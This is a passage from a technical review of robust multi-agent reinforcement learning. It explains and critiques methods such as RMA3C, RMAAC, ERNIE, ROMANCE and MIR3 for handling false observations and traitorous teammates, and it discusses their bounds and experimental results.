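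The new bound is smaller than the earlier one only when there are many agents. With ten actions per agent, 20 steps, a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, the two bounds are equal at about seven agents. At that point, Wang's formula gives about 320 billion samples per state, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice, but this figure is too large to use for planning a training run.

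Wang's algorithm also assumes known rewards, a finite list of states and a simulator that can start from any state and action. Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) lets agents learn by playing episodes, but its bounds again grow with the number of joint actions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) avoids that growth and handles very large or infinite state spaces, but only for games whose structure a linear function can represent.

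None of these guarantees covers the neural-network critics of MADDPG and M3DDPG. The equilibria also need a mediator during play, but MADDPG's actors choose their actions independently after training.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) brings the same kind of uncertainty set to deep networks. It adds a worst case over the dynamics to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, three established methods that combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the whole team. In the experiments, teams learn to control a simulated building, and then the climate or the season changes. No agent's actions could imitate these changes, so they test the part of the problem that M3DDPG leaves out.

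## What if agents receive false observations?

A faulty or hacked sensor can make an agent respond to a situation that does not exist. M3DDPG does not train agents for this, because its actors always receive true observations. If its observation contains an error $\delta_i$, agent i takes the action $\mu_i(o_i + \delta_i)$ instead of $\mu_i(o_i)$, even though the other agents' policies and the dynamics are the same as in training.

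The mistake also affects agents that observe everything correctly. In an example from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023), two agents cross paths on the way to their goals. One receives the wrong position for the other, takes a straight path that looks clear, and causes a collision that reduces both agents' rewards. To the second agent, the first behaved like an opponent that had changed its behavior. In cooperative navigation, a misled agent may head for a landmark that a teammate is already covering and leave another one empty.

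Random sensor noise is easier to handle than an attack. If the noise follows a fixed rule, the problem is ordinary partial observability, and agents can learn what their readings usually mean. An attacker, however, adapts to the agents' policy and picks the false reading that does the most harm. The large study by Li, Mao and colleagues included random noise, gradient steps that mislead the policy, and attackers that learn to do damage over a whole episode.

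### No policy is best in every state

In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues give each agent its own adversary, which knows the true state and shows the agent another state from a permitted set around it. The agents share one reward. If χ is the adversaries' joint policy, the worst-case value of the agents' policy π in state s is

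$$\bar V_\pi(s) = \min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$$

In an ordinary single-agent problem with finitely many states, at least one policy has the highest value in every state. Han and colleagues prove that this can fail when an adversary alters the observations.

A game with one agent and one decision shows why an agent may have no policy that is best in every state. In state A, going left earns 10 and going right earns 0. In state B, going right earns 1 and going left earns 0. The adversary can make either state look like the other. Always going left guarantees 10 in state A, and always going right guarantees 1 in state B, but no policy guarantees both because the agent cannot reliably tell which state it is in. For a similar reason, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. The agents and adversaries have an equilibrium in each state taken separately, but these equilibria may require contradictory behaviour.

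Han and colleagues therefore weight the states by how likely an episode is to start in them. A robust agent policy maximizes the average worst-case value:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\bar V_\pi(s_0)\right]$$

They prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, if episodes start in state A with probability q, always going left earns 10q on average and always going right earns 1 − q, so left is better when q is above 1/11. The agent then earns nothing in state B, because the policy is chosen for its average reward over starting states.

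### RMA3C

Han and colleagues built RMA3C (robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic) to find such policies with neural networks. It adds an adversary network to each agent's actor and critic. The adversary takes the true state and outputs a shift, limited to d in each component. Training adjusts the actor to raise the team's return and the adversary to lower it, while the critic evaluates the true state and the actions. Unlike in M3DDPG, the agents act on the shifted state in the simulator.

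The table gives average rewards per episode in the particle world. Exchange target is another cooperative task.

| Task | Disturbance | MADDPG | M3DDPG | RMA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Random noise | −487.67 | −478.96 | −390.20 |
| | Trained adversary | −537.56 | −515.85 | −400.82 |
| Exchange target | Random noise | −55.79 | −54.40 | −46.23 |
| | Trained adversary | −71.65 | −70.68 | −50.23 |
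| Keep-away | Random noise | −11.21 | −11.28 | −9.02 |
| | Trained adversary | −14.72 | −13.51 | −9.64 |
| Physical deception | Random noise | 1.24 | 1.30 | 2.48 |
| | Trained adversary | −0.95 | −0.70 | 1.23 |

RMA3C had the best score in every row. In cooperative navigation with random noise, it did almost as well as MADDPG did with true observations (−388.59). The largest improvement Han and colleagues quote for these tests is 54%, over MAPPO in exchange target. RMA3C's improvement over MADDPG in the same task is 30%.

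The baselines also trained under these disturbances, so exposure during training does not by itself explain the gap. But the test adversary was trained against RMA3C's agents, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to MADDPG or M3DDPG teams. Training a new adversary against each team, with the team's policies frozen, would have come closer to that team's worst case.

### An equilibrium between agents and adversaries

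He et al. look for an equilibrium so that their definition also works when agents have different rewards, where maximizing a single worst-case value makes less sense. Each agent again has an adversary that alters its observation within a distance ε and receives the negative of the agent's reward. In a robust equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can do more harm by changing only its own. Both conditions must hold in every state.

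Their theorem states that a robust equilibrium exists under five conditions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards and dynamics do not change over time.
- In each state, the adversary's possible choices correspond one-to-one with the states it can show.
- All agents share one reward.

The last condition rules out the conflicts of interest that motivated the choice of an equilibrium in the first place.

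The five conditions do not seem to be enough, either. The game with states A and B satisfies all of them if γ is 0, meaning only the immediate reward counts. Always going left would earn the agent 10 in state A, and always going right would earn it 1 in state B, so an equilibrium would have to give it both. The agent can earn both only if its observations differ between the two states, but then the adversary does better by swapping them. So this game has no robust equilibrium. The theorem appears to also need the condition that the best behaviour in different states does not conflict.

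In a test game by He and colleagues, two players earn 1 each if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and the state changes after every success. With true observations, they can succeed at every step, for a discounted return of 100 each when γ is 0.99. If adversaries can swap the states that the players observe, choosing actions at random is a robust equilibrium. The players then succeed half the time, for a return of 50. The learning algorithm that He and colleagues developed for small games reached 49.99 after about 7,000 steps.

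This protection is worthwhile only against frequent attacks. In one of the game's ordinary equilibria, the first player always takes the same action and the second responds to the state. If an adversary falsifies the second player's observation with probability p, the pair succeeds with probability 1 − p, which beats random play whenever p is below one half. He et al. tested adversaries that attacked more than half the time.

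### RMAAC

For larger problems, He and colleagues developed RMAAC (robust multi-agent actor-critic). Like RMA3C, it trains an adversary network alongside each actor, but its critics also take the adversaries' choices as input. To improve an adversary, RMAAC traces how the adversary's choice changes the false observation, then the agent's action, and then the critic's estimate. The adversary either adds a shift directly to the observation or sets the mean of Gaussian noise added to it.

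He and colleagues tested RMAAC on five particle-world tasks, using the adversaries from its own training. RMAAC agents earned higher average rewards than MADDPG and M3DDPG agents in every task, except in keep-away with direct shifts. With true observations, RMAAC did best only in predator-prey, which they regard as the usual trade-off of preparing for the worst case. With ordinary random noise, it led in three tasks and was roughly tied in cooperative navigation. They plot these averages as bars after adding 100 to the rewards to make them positive, which makes the relative differences hard to judge.

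RMAAC's reward rose in all five tasks when the policy received the last few observations instead of only the current one, from 5.71 to 7.72 in physical deception but only from −210.41 to −208.19 in cooperative navigation. Past observations probably help because they make a false one easier to notice, for example when another agent seems to jump across the plane. Standard MADDPG actors receive only the current observation.

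The perturbation size, ε, also affected RMAAC's training reward. He and colleagues trained RMAAC in three tasks with values of ε from 0.01 to 2. Training reward was lowest at ε = 2 in all three and about the same for all values up to 0.1.

### ERNIE's smoothness penalty

An adversary network is one more thing to train. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, by Bukharin, Li and colleagues, does without one. Its method, ERNIE, penalizes a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. For agent k, the penalty is

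$$R_k(o_k) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi_k(o_k + \delta),\, \pi_k(o_k)\big)$$

where D measures the difference between two outputs. For a stochastic policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a deterministic policy like MADDPG's, it is the distance between the two actions. A few gradient steps find a shift δ that changes the output as much as possible, and the program adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the actor's loss.

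Suppose an actor's steering changes by 50 for each unit of change in an observed position. A sensor error of 0.02 then changes the steering by 1. If the penalty reduces this slope to 5, the same error changes the steering by only 0.1.

M3DDPG uses the critic to search for harmful changes, while ERNIE uses the actor. Errors in the critic therefore do not affect ERNIE's search, but the search also does not account for consequences, so a change of action that would cause a collision gets the same penalty as an equally large change that would be harmless.

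Bukharin and colleagues prove that if the rewards and dynamics change only gradually with the state, some smooth policy is close to optimal. This assumption can fail near obstacles. A robot approaching a pillar should pass it on whichever side is nearer, but a smooth deterministic policy has to change gradually from steering left to steering right as the robot's position changes, so somewhere in between it steers straight at the pillar. A stochastic policy can instead gradually change the probability of passing on each side. Bukharin and colleagues expect most environments to be at least partly smooth, and suggest that future work could vary λ with the state.

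### How much does smoothness guarantee?

A policy has smoothness L if its action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the state:

$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s')\|_1 \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

A smaller L means a smoother policy. If false observations never differ from the truth by more than ε, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then Bukharin and colleagues show that the value of the policy changes by at most

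$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy acting on false observations. At each step, the false observation changes the action probabilities by at most Lε in total. After t steps, the probabilities of being in the various states have therefore changed by at most tLε. Adding up the discounted effect on the rewards gives the bound. It holds for any pattern of errors, including an attack, and does not require a smooth environment.

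The table shows it for L = 1 and ε = 0.01. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, two values can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), which the last column gives for comparison.

| Discount factor γ | Bound on the change in value | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound permits any change at all. In general it is informative only if Lε is less than 1 − γ. It is loose because it assumes that every error pushes the agent further off course and that the agent never recovers, whereas a predator that turns the wrong way can usually turn back a moment later. Part of the looseness is avoidable. The two terms in the proof add up to

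$$\frac{\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is half the published bound.

For a team, L describes the joint policy of all the agents and can be as large as the sum of their individual values. Three agents with L = 1 each would raise the bound at γ = 0.95 from 8 to 24. The definition also compares probabilities, so when actions are continuous, it treats two slightly different forces chosen by MADDPG's deterministic actors as entirely different actions. It therefore does not suit these actors, and the theorem motivates the penalty for them but does not provide a guarantee.

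### Leader-follower training

Bukharin and colleagues found that training with the penalty could be unstable. In the simplest version, the program finds the worst shift δ and then updates the policy as if δ were fixed. But the worst shift depends on the policy, so it can change abruptly after each update, and the next update has to respond to a different attack.

ERNIE therefore treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy leads and the attack follows. The attack consists of K gradient steps, so its result $\delta^K$ is a known function of the policy's parameters θ. The policy can take this into account through a second term in its gradient:

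$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta^K}\,\frac{\partial \delta^K}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term reduces the policy's reaction to the current attack. The second accounts for how the attack will change when the policy does.

ERNIE needs modestly more computation than MADDPG. In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with MADDPG, 1.83 with ERNIE and 3.25 with Bukharin and colleagues' version of M3DDPG.

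### ERNIE in traffic control and the particle world

In the traffic experiments, four agents learned to control the lights at a two-by-two grid of intersections. Bukharin and colleagues added ERNIE to two existing algorithms, QCOMBO and COMA, trained them without disturbances, and then changed the observations or the traffic. QCOMBO's reward dropped after small changes but was more stable with ERNIE. Over ten training runs, the best runs were equally good with and without ERNIE, but ERNIE made the worst runs much better.

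The control version, which used Gaussian noise instead of the worst shift, worked well when the test also added Gaussian noise to the observations but badly when the cars' speed changed. The direction of the shifts therefore seems to matter.

For COMA, the average rewards were as follows. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Test condition | COMA | With ERNIE | With ERNIE, no leader-follower training |
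|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −93.97 | −78.39 | −83.07 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | −108.05 | −86.37 | −84.66 |
| Observation noise 1.0 | −113.24 | −102.45 | −101.37 |
| Cars at 30 m/s | −108.45 | −91.73 | −91.69 |

Both versions of ERNIE beat plain COMA in every condition, but they also scored higher without disturbance. Under the stronger noise, full ERNIE lost 24 points from its undisturbed score and COMA lost 19, so full ERNIE's lead there comes from its higher undisturbed score. Full ERNIE lost less than COMA under mild noise (8 points against 14) and slightly less when the cars' speed changed (13 against 14). Leader-follower training improved the undisturbed score but not the scores under noise.

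ERNIE's results on larger road networks depended on the base algorithm. Bukharin and colleagues used four copies of the trained agents to control a four-by-four grid. Adding ERNIE raised QCOMBO's reward from −401.64 to −217.21 but slightly lowered COMA's, from −384.17 to −394.14.

MADDPG with ERNIE did as well as MADDPG alone or better in four particle-world tasks with increasing noise in the cooperating agents' observations. In tests with up to 30 agents, a version of ERNIE for large teams, which represents the other agents by their average, lost reward more slowly than MADDPG or M3DDPG as noise increased.

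### Why would M3DDPG help against observation noise?

In the particle-world tests, Bukharin and colleagues were also surprised to find that M3DDPG gave some protection against noisy observations, even though its training perturbs only actions. In the RMA3C table, M3DDPG teams likewise did better than MADDPG teams in all four tasks with a trained adversary, and in three of four with random noise.

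M3DDPG's advantage over MADDPG under false observations is small and not entirely consistent. In cooperative navigation, the adversary lowered M3DDPG's score by 125 and MADDPG's by 149, compared with teams that trained and played with true observations. In exchange target, M3DDPG lost more than MADDPG (31 against 26). The gap between the two methods in cooperative navigation was also only 22, while scores had a spread of more than 70 around each average.

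One explanation is that a teammate's false observation reaches the other agents as a changed action. Suppose a partner's push changes by 2 for each unit of error in its observation. An error of 0.05 then shifts its push by 0.1, the largest shift Li and colleagues tried for M3DDPG. The other agents have trained for a partner that behaves this way, so they cope better with the mistakes of others, though they are no better at noticing that their own observations are false.

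Agents that depend less on what their partners do may also react less to errors in their partners' observed positions, which would give a misled agent some protection too. Alternatively, M3DDPG may have scored better because tuning its step size in each setting gave it more chances of a good score than MADDPG had. Adding noise to only one agent's observations would help separate these explanations. If M3DDPG helps only through the misled agent's partners, using it to train them should affect the results, but using it to train the misled agent should not.

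### A penalty for changed joint actions

ERNIE also has a variant for agents that act unexpectedly, called ERNIE-A. It leaves the observations alone and penalizes the team's critic if its estimate changes a lot when up to K agents switch actions:

$$R^A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}'\,:\,\text{at most } K \text{ actions differ}} \big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}')\big)^2$$

To find the worst switch, the program tries every alternative action for every agent, keeps the one that changes the estimate most, and repeats this until it has changed K actions. In the experiments, K = 1 was enough. Bukharin and colleagues then had an adversary change the action of one randomly chosen traffic agent 3% or 5% of the time. Teams trained with ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the baselines.

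ERNIE-A's penalty is designed to make the critic less accurate. In the hunting game, surrounding the prey earns 10 if the partner also surrounds and 0 if it guards. The penalty pulls the critic's estimates for these two cases closer together, so the critic undervalues surrounding when the partner is reliable. M3DDPG also makes an agent more cautious, but it assumes the other agents' actions are harmful and counts only changes that lower the agent's return, whereas ERNIE-A penalizes changes in either direction.

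### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues used ERNIE as a baseline in 2026, along with agents trained against ATLA, a learned attacker that alters observations to minimize the team's return. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) applies the same worst-case model of false observations to off-policy actor-critic methods, the family that includes DDPG, but for a single agent.

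*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines a penalty like ERNIE's with training on attacked observations. Four robots must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, and each sees only the 25 cells around it. All four use the same network, so an attack that works on one robot may work on the others, and one wrong move can block a neighbour and jam the team.

The first method, Adv-PPO, replaces about 30% of the training observations with attacked ones. It penalizes changes in the policy when the observations shift slightly, both for the worst such shift and for a random one. It also saves the version of the policy that does best under attack, rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward. A second method, Adv-PPO+MACER, trains the policy further to keep its preferred action when random noise disturbs the input. The table gives the percentage of robots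 that reached their goals. In the attacked columns, the attacker takes ten gradient steps from each of five random starting points, and the score is the lowest of the five.

| Method | True observations | Attack, ε = 0.20 | Attack, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a defence | 95.8% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

Unlike RMAAC, both methods lose almost no performance when observations are true. Ahmed emphasises a larger improvement, from 2.5% without a defence to 59.2% and 77.5% with the two methods. These figures are each policy's worst result over 21 kinds and strengths of disturbance. He attributes the 2.5% to a single gradient step with ε = 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where a ten-step search of the same size left the undefended robots at 72.5%. Either the 2.5% came from another disturbance,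 or the ten-step search failed to find the most damaging disturbances and the table overstates how robust all three policies are.

Unlike the attackers in RMA3C and RMAAC, Ahmed's stays fixed, computing its shifts from a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attacker changed along with the policy, the policy soon became nearly deterministic and stopped exploring. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* had instead kept both sides learning because agents can overfit to a fixed adversary. Ahmed's tests provide some evidence against overfitting here, because they attack each policy using its own gradients, and the policy did not face such attacks in this part of its training.

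Ahmed also calculates a certificate by a technique called randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of an observation and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the policy chooses this action with probability p, no shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.13. The average for Adv-PPO+MACER was 0.141. This is far too small to cover the attacks in the table. An observation has 75 values, and changing each of them by 0.2 gives a shift of length 1.73.

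The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, which the robots do not use because it lowers their success rate with true observations to about 65%. After the other training had finished, Ahmed trained a variant for smoothness on states that another policy had visited but that the variant itself seldom reached. This variant had a larger average radius (0.207) but only a 57.5% success rate with true observations.

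## What if only some teammates fail or turn hostile?

M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others were working against it. In a team of ten robots, one may break down or be hacked, but nine are unlikely to turn hostile together. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* argues that M3DDPG and ROMAX, which Sun and colleagues built on the same minimax objective, therefore produce agents that are either too pessimistic or too weakly defended. This objection also applies to ERNIE, but less strongly, because ERNIE's main penalty concerns observations, and in its experiments the variant for changed actions had to consider only one misbehaving agent at a time.

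Both failings appeared in the earlier hunting game, where a predator always guards under the full minimax objective and always surrounds if training shifts its partner's action only slightly. Suppose a loyal partner surrounds, a traitor guards, and the partner is a traitor with probability 0.1. Always surrounding then earns 9 on average, while always guarding earns 5.9, which is 3.1 less. A predator that could tell loyal partners from traitors would surround when its partner is loyal and guard when its partner is a traitor, earning 9.5 on average.

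### Counting the possible traitors

If each of N agents may be loyal or hostile, there are 2ᴺ − 1 possible sets of traitors, leaving out the empty one. A team of three has 7 and a team of ten has 1,023. Writing φ for one such set and $\pi_\alpha$ for the traitors' policy, the paper gives the team's objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \Big[ V_\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi, \pi_\alpha}(s, \phi)\big] \Big]$$

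The first term is the value when everyone is loyal. The second is the value under the most harmful behaviour of each set of traitors, averaged over the sets. A team cannot know in advance which set it will face, so one policy has to work for all of them.

The formula does not specify how likely each set of traitors is. If all 1,023 sets count equally, a team of ten faces about five traitors on average, and the ten sets with a single traitor make up less than 1% of the total. Such an average would be nearly as pessimistic as M3DDPG's assumption.

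### Training against many attackers

The direct approach, used in ROM-Q (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021), is to train on different sets of traitors in turn. Its weakness is that each set gets too little training for the traitors to learn how to do serious damage. With 10,000 episodes and 1,023 sets, each set comes up about ten times. In the tests described below, ROM-Q teams earned more against the adversaries from their own training than against attackers trained afterwards, which fits this explanation.

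*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, a method that looks for a varied collection of strong attackers instead of going through every set. At each time step, an attacker either waits or picks one agent and forces it to take the action that the agent's own value estimates rank lowest. It may attack only K times per episode, because the team could learn nothing if an attacker ruined every move. Attackers tend to use up these attacks right away, so training also penalizes them for attacking too readily.

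A population of n attackers learns together by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}}^{\,j} \;-\; \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The first term trains each attacker to lower the team's return. The second, with weight β, rewards variety in the population by measuring how far each attacker's choice of victim differs from the population's average choice. Two attackers that always pick the same agent score 0, and two that always pick different agents score log 2, or about 0.69. MADDPG's policy ensembles have no such term, so their members can become alike.

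The team can forget earlier attacks even when the current population of attackers is varied. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers, chosen for the harm they do and how much they differ from one another. Training alternates between improving the team against attackers drawn from the archive and evolving new attackers against the improved team.

ROMANCE's K attacks may hit different agents at different moments, whereas a hijacked robot stays hostile. A team trained this way gets more practice at recovering from sudden bad moves than at working around one member that is hostile from start to finish.

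### Working out who is hostile

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* has agents infer which teammates are hostile while they play. In a Byzantine failure, a component may do anything, including the worst thing possible. At the start of each episode, every agent receives a hidden type, 0 for loyal or 1 for hostile, which stays fixed until the episode ends. An adversary's policy replaces the actions of any hostile agent. The other agents can update their beliefs about the types with Bayes' rule as they watch.

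The paper distinguishes two objectives. In the first, the team maximizes its worst-case value averaged over the prior probabilities p(θ) of the types θ. In the second, it uses the probabilities given the history H observed so far:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\big]$$

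Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy. Game theorists call the corresponding equilibria *ex ante* and *ex interim*. M3DDPG and ROMAX are the special case of the framework in which every type is 1, so there is nothing to infer.

Suppose the hunting game is played repeatedly. A loyal partner surrounds 90% of the time, a traitor surrounds 10% of the time, and the prior probability that the partner is a traitor is 0.1. At first the predator expects its partner to surround with probability 0.82, which is above the threshold of 5/9, so it surrounds too. If the partner guards once, the probability that it is a traitor rises to 0.5 and the chance that it surrounds next falls to 0.5, so the predator switches to guarding. If the partner surrounds in the next round, the probability that it is a traitor drops back to 0.1 and cooperation resumes. An agent that relied on the prior alone would keep surrounding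 throughout.

The paper proves that, as time goes to infinity, policies of the second kind do at least as well as those of the first against the worst-case adversary, because beliefs converge to the true types. This convergence requires behaviour that reveals the types, so the guarantee does not cover a traitor that acts loyally until betrayal does the most harm. It also does not cover StarCraft battles and robot tasks, which are short enough that an agent may identify the traitor only after the damage is done.

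If a teammate could be a traitor, there may be no equilibrium in which every agent acts deterministically, so the best policies are generally random. MADDPG and M3DDPG train deterministic actors, which are at a disadvantage against an opponent that knows their policies, as in the earlier matching pennies example.

To find an *ex interim* equilibrium, the paper develops an actor-critic algorithm that converges under certain conditions. In a matrix game, a foraging task and StarCraft battles, the trained teams withstood worst-case traitors, randomly acting allies and false observations better than the baselines did. Only one agent could be attacked in each episode. The researchers say the work could easily be extended to several traitors or to one that attacks intermittently.

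### MIR3: training without an adversary

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* drops the adversary altogether. Its method, MIR3, trains the team under ordinary conditions and penalizes agents for letting their actions depend too heavily on what they have observed. The team maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\big)\right], \qquad I(\mathbf{h}; \mathbf{a}) = H(\mathbf{a}) - H(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})$$

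where $\mathbf{h}_t$ contains the agents' histories of observations and actions, $\mathbf{a}_t$ their current actions, and λ the weight of the penalty. The mutual information I measures how much the histories reveal about the actions. Suppose a teammate goes left or right with equal probability. An agent that always copies it has a mutual information of 1 bit, one that copies it 75% of the time has 0.19 bits, and one that ignores it has none.

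The reasoning is that a traitor's actions change the state, which changes what its teammates observe and therefore what they do. Agents that react less to their histories are harder to mislead. The reward term keeps them from ignoring information they need.

The penalty can also be seen as pulling the agent towards actions that are useful in most situations. Mutual information is the average distance between the agent's policy in a given situation and its overall mix of actions. In StarCraft, that mix includes a lot of advancing and attacking, so an agent trained with the penalty tends to do these when a teammate behaves oddly. An entropy bonus would instead pull the agent towards choosing all actions equally often, including useless ones.

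With MADDPG as the base algorithm, training runs as follows.

1. The team plays without an adversary, and the program stores the episodes.
2. A separate network learns to estimate the mutual information between each agent's history and its actions.
3. The program adds up the agents' estimates, multiplies the sum by λ and subtracts the result from the reward.
4. It updates the critics with this reduced reward, and the actors as in MADDPG.

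The penalty applies equally to all the information in an agent's history, including enemy positions, the agent's own health, its teammates' behaviour and the evidence about who is hostile. MIR3 therefore discourages agents from relying on the same histories that the Bayesian method needs to identify a traitor.

### Is the lower bound a guarantee?

MIR3's main theoretical claim is that the penalized reward is a lower bound on the team's objective J, the sum of its return without traitors and its average worst-case return over the sets of traitors:

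$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\big]$$

If this is right, training without traitors still raises a lower bound on the team's performance with them. J in this inequality also includes a bonus for random behaviour, and the proof assumes that a traitor is more likely to choose harmful actions but doesn't always choose the worst one.

The proof also assumes that all histories are equally likely once averaged over the sets of traitors. The researchers defend this as reasonable for a team that knows nothing about the attack, but concede that it may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose.

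A more serious problem is that, partway through, the proof drops the reward the team earns under attack from the inequality. This is valid if that reward is never negative, but the resulting bound depends only on how the team behaves in ordinary episodes, so two teams with the same bound can perform very differently when a teammate turns hostile.

The hunting game shows that the bound may guarantee little, so the case for MIR3 has to rest on its experiments. The game has only one decision and no history, so the mutual information is zero for every policy and the penalty has no effect. MIR3 would train both predators to surround, for 10 each. The bound correctly says that J is at least 10, but a predator that surrounds earns nothing if its partner turns traitor and guards, while one that had learned to guard would still earn 5. MIR3 can stop a traitor from misleading its teammates, but a plan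 that needs both partners still fails if one of them doesn't do its share.

### MIR3 against M3DDPG and other defences

The experiments used six StarCraft battles and a task in which ten robots scattered around an arena have to gather. The baselines were undefended MADDPG, M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q. In StarCraft, the researchers also built the defences on QMIX, a value-combining method, but they tested M3DDPG and ROMAX only with MADDPG because both need its centralized critic.

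The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. They then froze the team, handed one agent to an attacker and trained the attacker to minimize the team's reward. They repeated this for every agent in the team, which produced 50 attackers per method in the gathering task. For tests with two traitors, they drew five pairs at random. A single traitor made the original StarCraft battles impossible to win, so they gave the team extra units. In one battle, four marines, one of them a traitor, faced three enemies.

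MIR3 teams were the most robust in all six battles with both base algorithms, and also when there were two traitors. They did as well as the undefended teams when everyone was loyal. The written results do not rank M3DDPG consistently against ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q. With a traitor on the team, marines trained with MADDPG walked forward without shooting and died. Marines trained with defences other than MIR3 were rarely misled in this way, but they stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time and eventually lost. MIR3's marines kept concentrating their fire. In a larger battle of nine marines against eight, every method did worse, and MIR3's marines sometimes failed to agree on a target.

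These experiments may understate what M3DDPG can do. The researchers used a step size of only 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in the gathering task because larger values kept it from converging. StarCraft actions are choices from a list, so they shifted the action probabilities instead of the actions. They write that they chose the largest value that gave the best robustness without making cooperative training impossible. The tuning was fair, but the results support the complaint about M3DDPG only for fully cooperative tasks, where every imagined opponent is actually a teammate.

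MIR3 is also sensitive to its penalty weight, λ. On the four-marine battle, small penalties improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary performance, but above λ = 0.0005 the agents could no longer use their histories, and both robustness and performance collapsed. The paper discusses two other defences, the Bayesian method and ROMANCE, but does not include them in its comparison.

MIR3's advantage in computing time is clearest in the gathering task. The table gives seconds per training epoch with MADDPG as the base.

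| Method | StarCraft | Gathering task |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.28 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 1.57 ± 0.12 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 2.16 ± 0.29 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 2.43 ± 0.29 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 ± 0.14 | 2.82 ± 0.40 |

In the gathering task, M3DDPG took 3.5 times as long as MADDPG, while MIR3 took only 3% longer than MADDPG. The StarCraft times vary too much to draw conclusions from small differences.

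### Ten robots with a traitor among them

Relying on a partner can leave robots stuck, as the gathering task shows. In simulation, robots trained with MADDPG had learned to form a tight group and wait for stragglers, so when the last robot was a traitor that stayed away, they waited forever. Robots trained with MIR3 gathered and then chased the traitor as it fled, although training had rewarded them only for coming together.

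The researchers then loaded the simulated policies, including the traitors', onto ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. With MADDPG, several robots malfunctioned and the group never formed. M3DDPG, ROM-Q, ERNIE and ROMAX did much better, though the traitor still led one or more robots astray. MIR3's robots gathered without being led astray, and earned 14.29% more reward on average than the best of the other methods.

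This is some of the most encouraging evidence for M3DDPG, and it is surprising given the tiny step size. But it may reflect robustness to changed dynamics more than to hostile teammates, because MADDPG had not failed so badly in simulation, and the real robots collided, slipped and misread their sensors. The attackers were also trained only in simulation, so they were probably weaker than the worst case. The 14.29% refers to average reward, not how often each method gathered the robots.

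The MIR3 paper acknowledges that MIR3 may do worse than explicit minimax training when a task has only one threat or very few. M3DDPG's original tasks fit that description well. In physical deception, for example, there is one adversary, and the agents know from the start who it is. The objection that minimax training is too pessimistic is therefore strongest for large teams with an unknown traitor and has little bearing on games with a known opponent.

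### Partners that sabotage themselves

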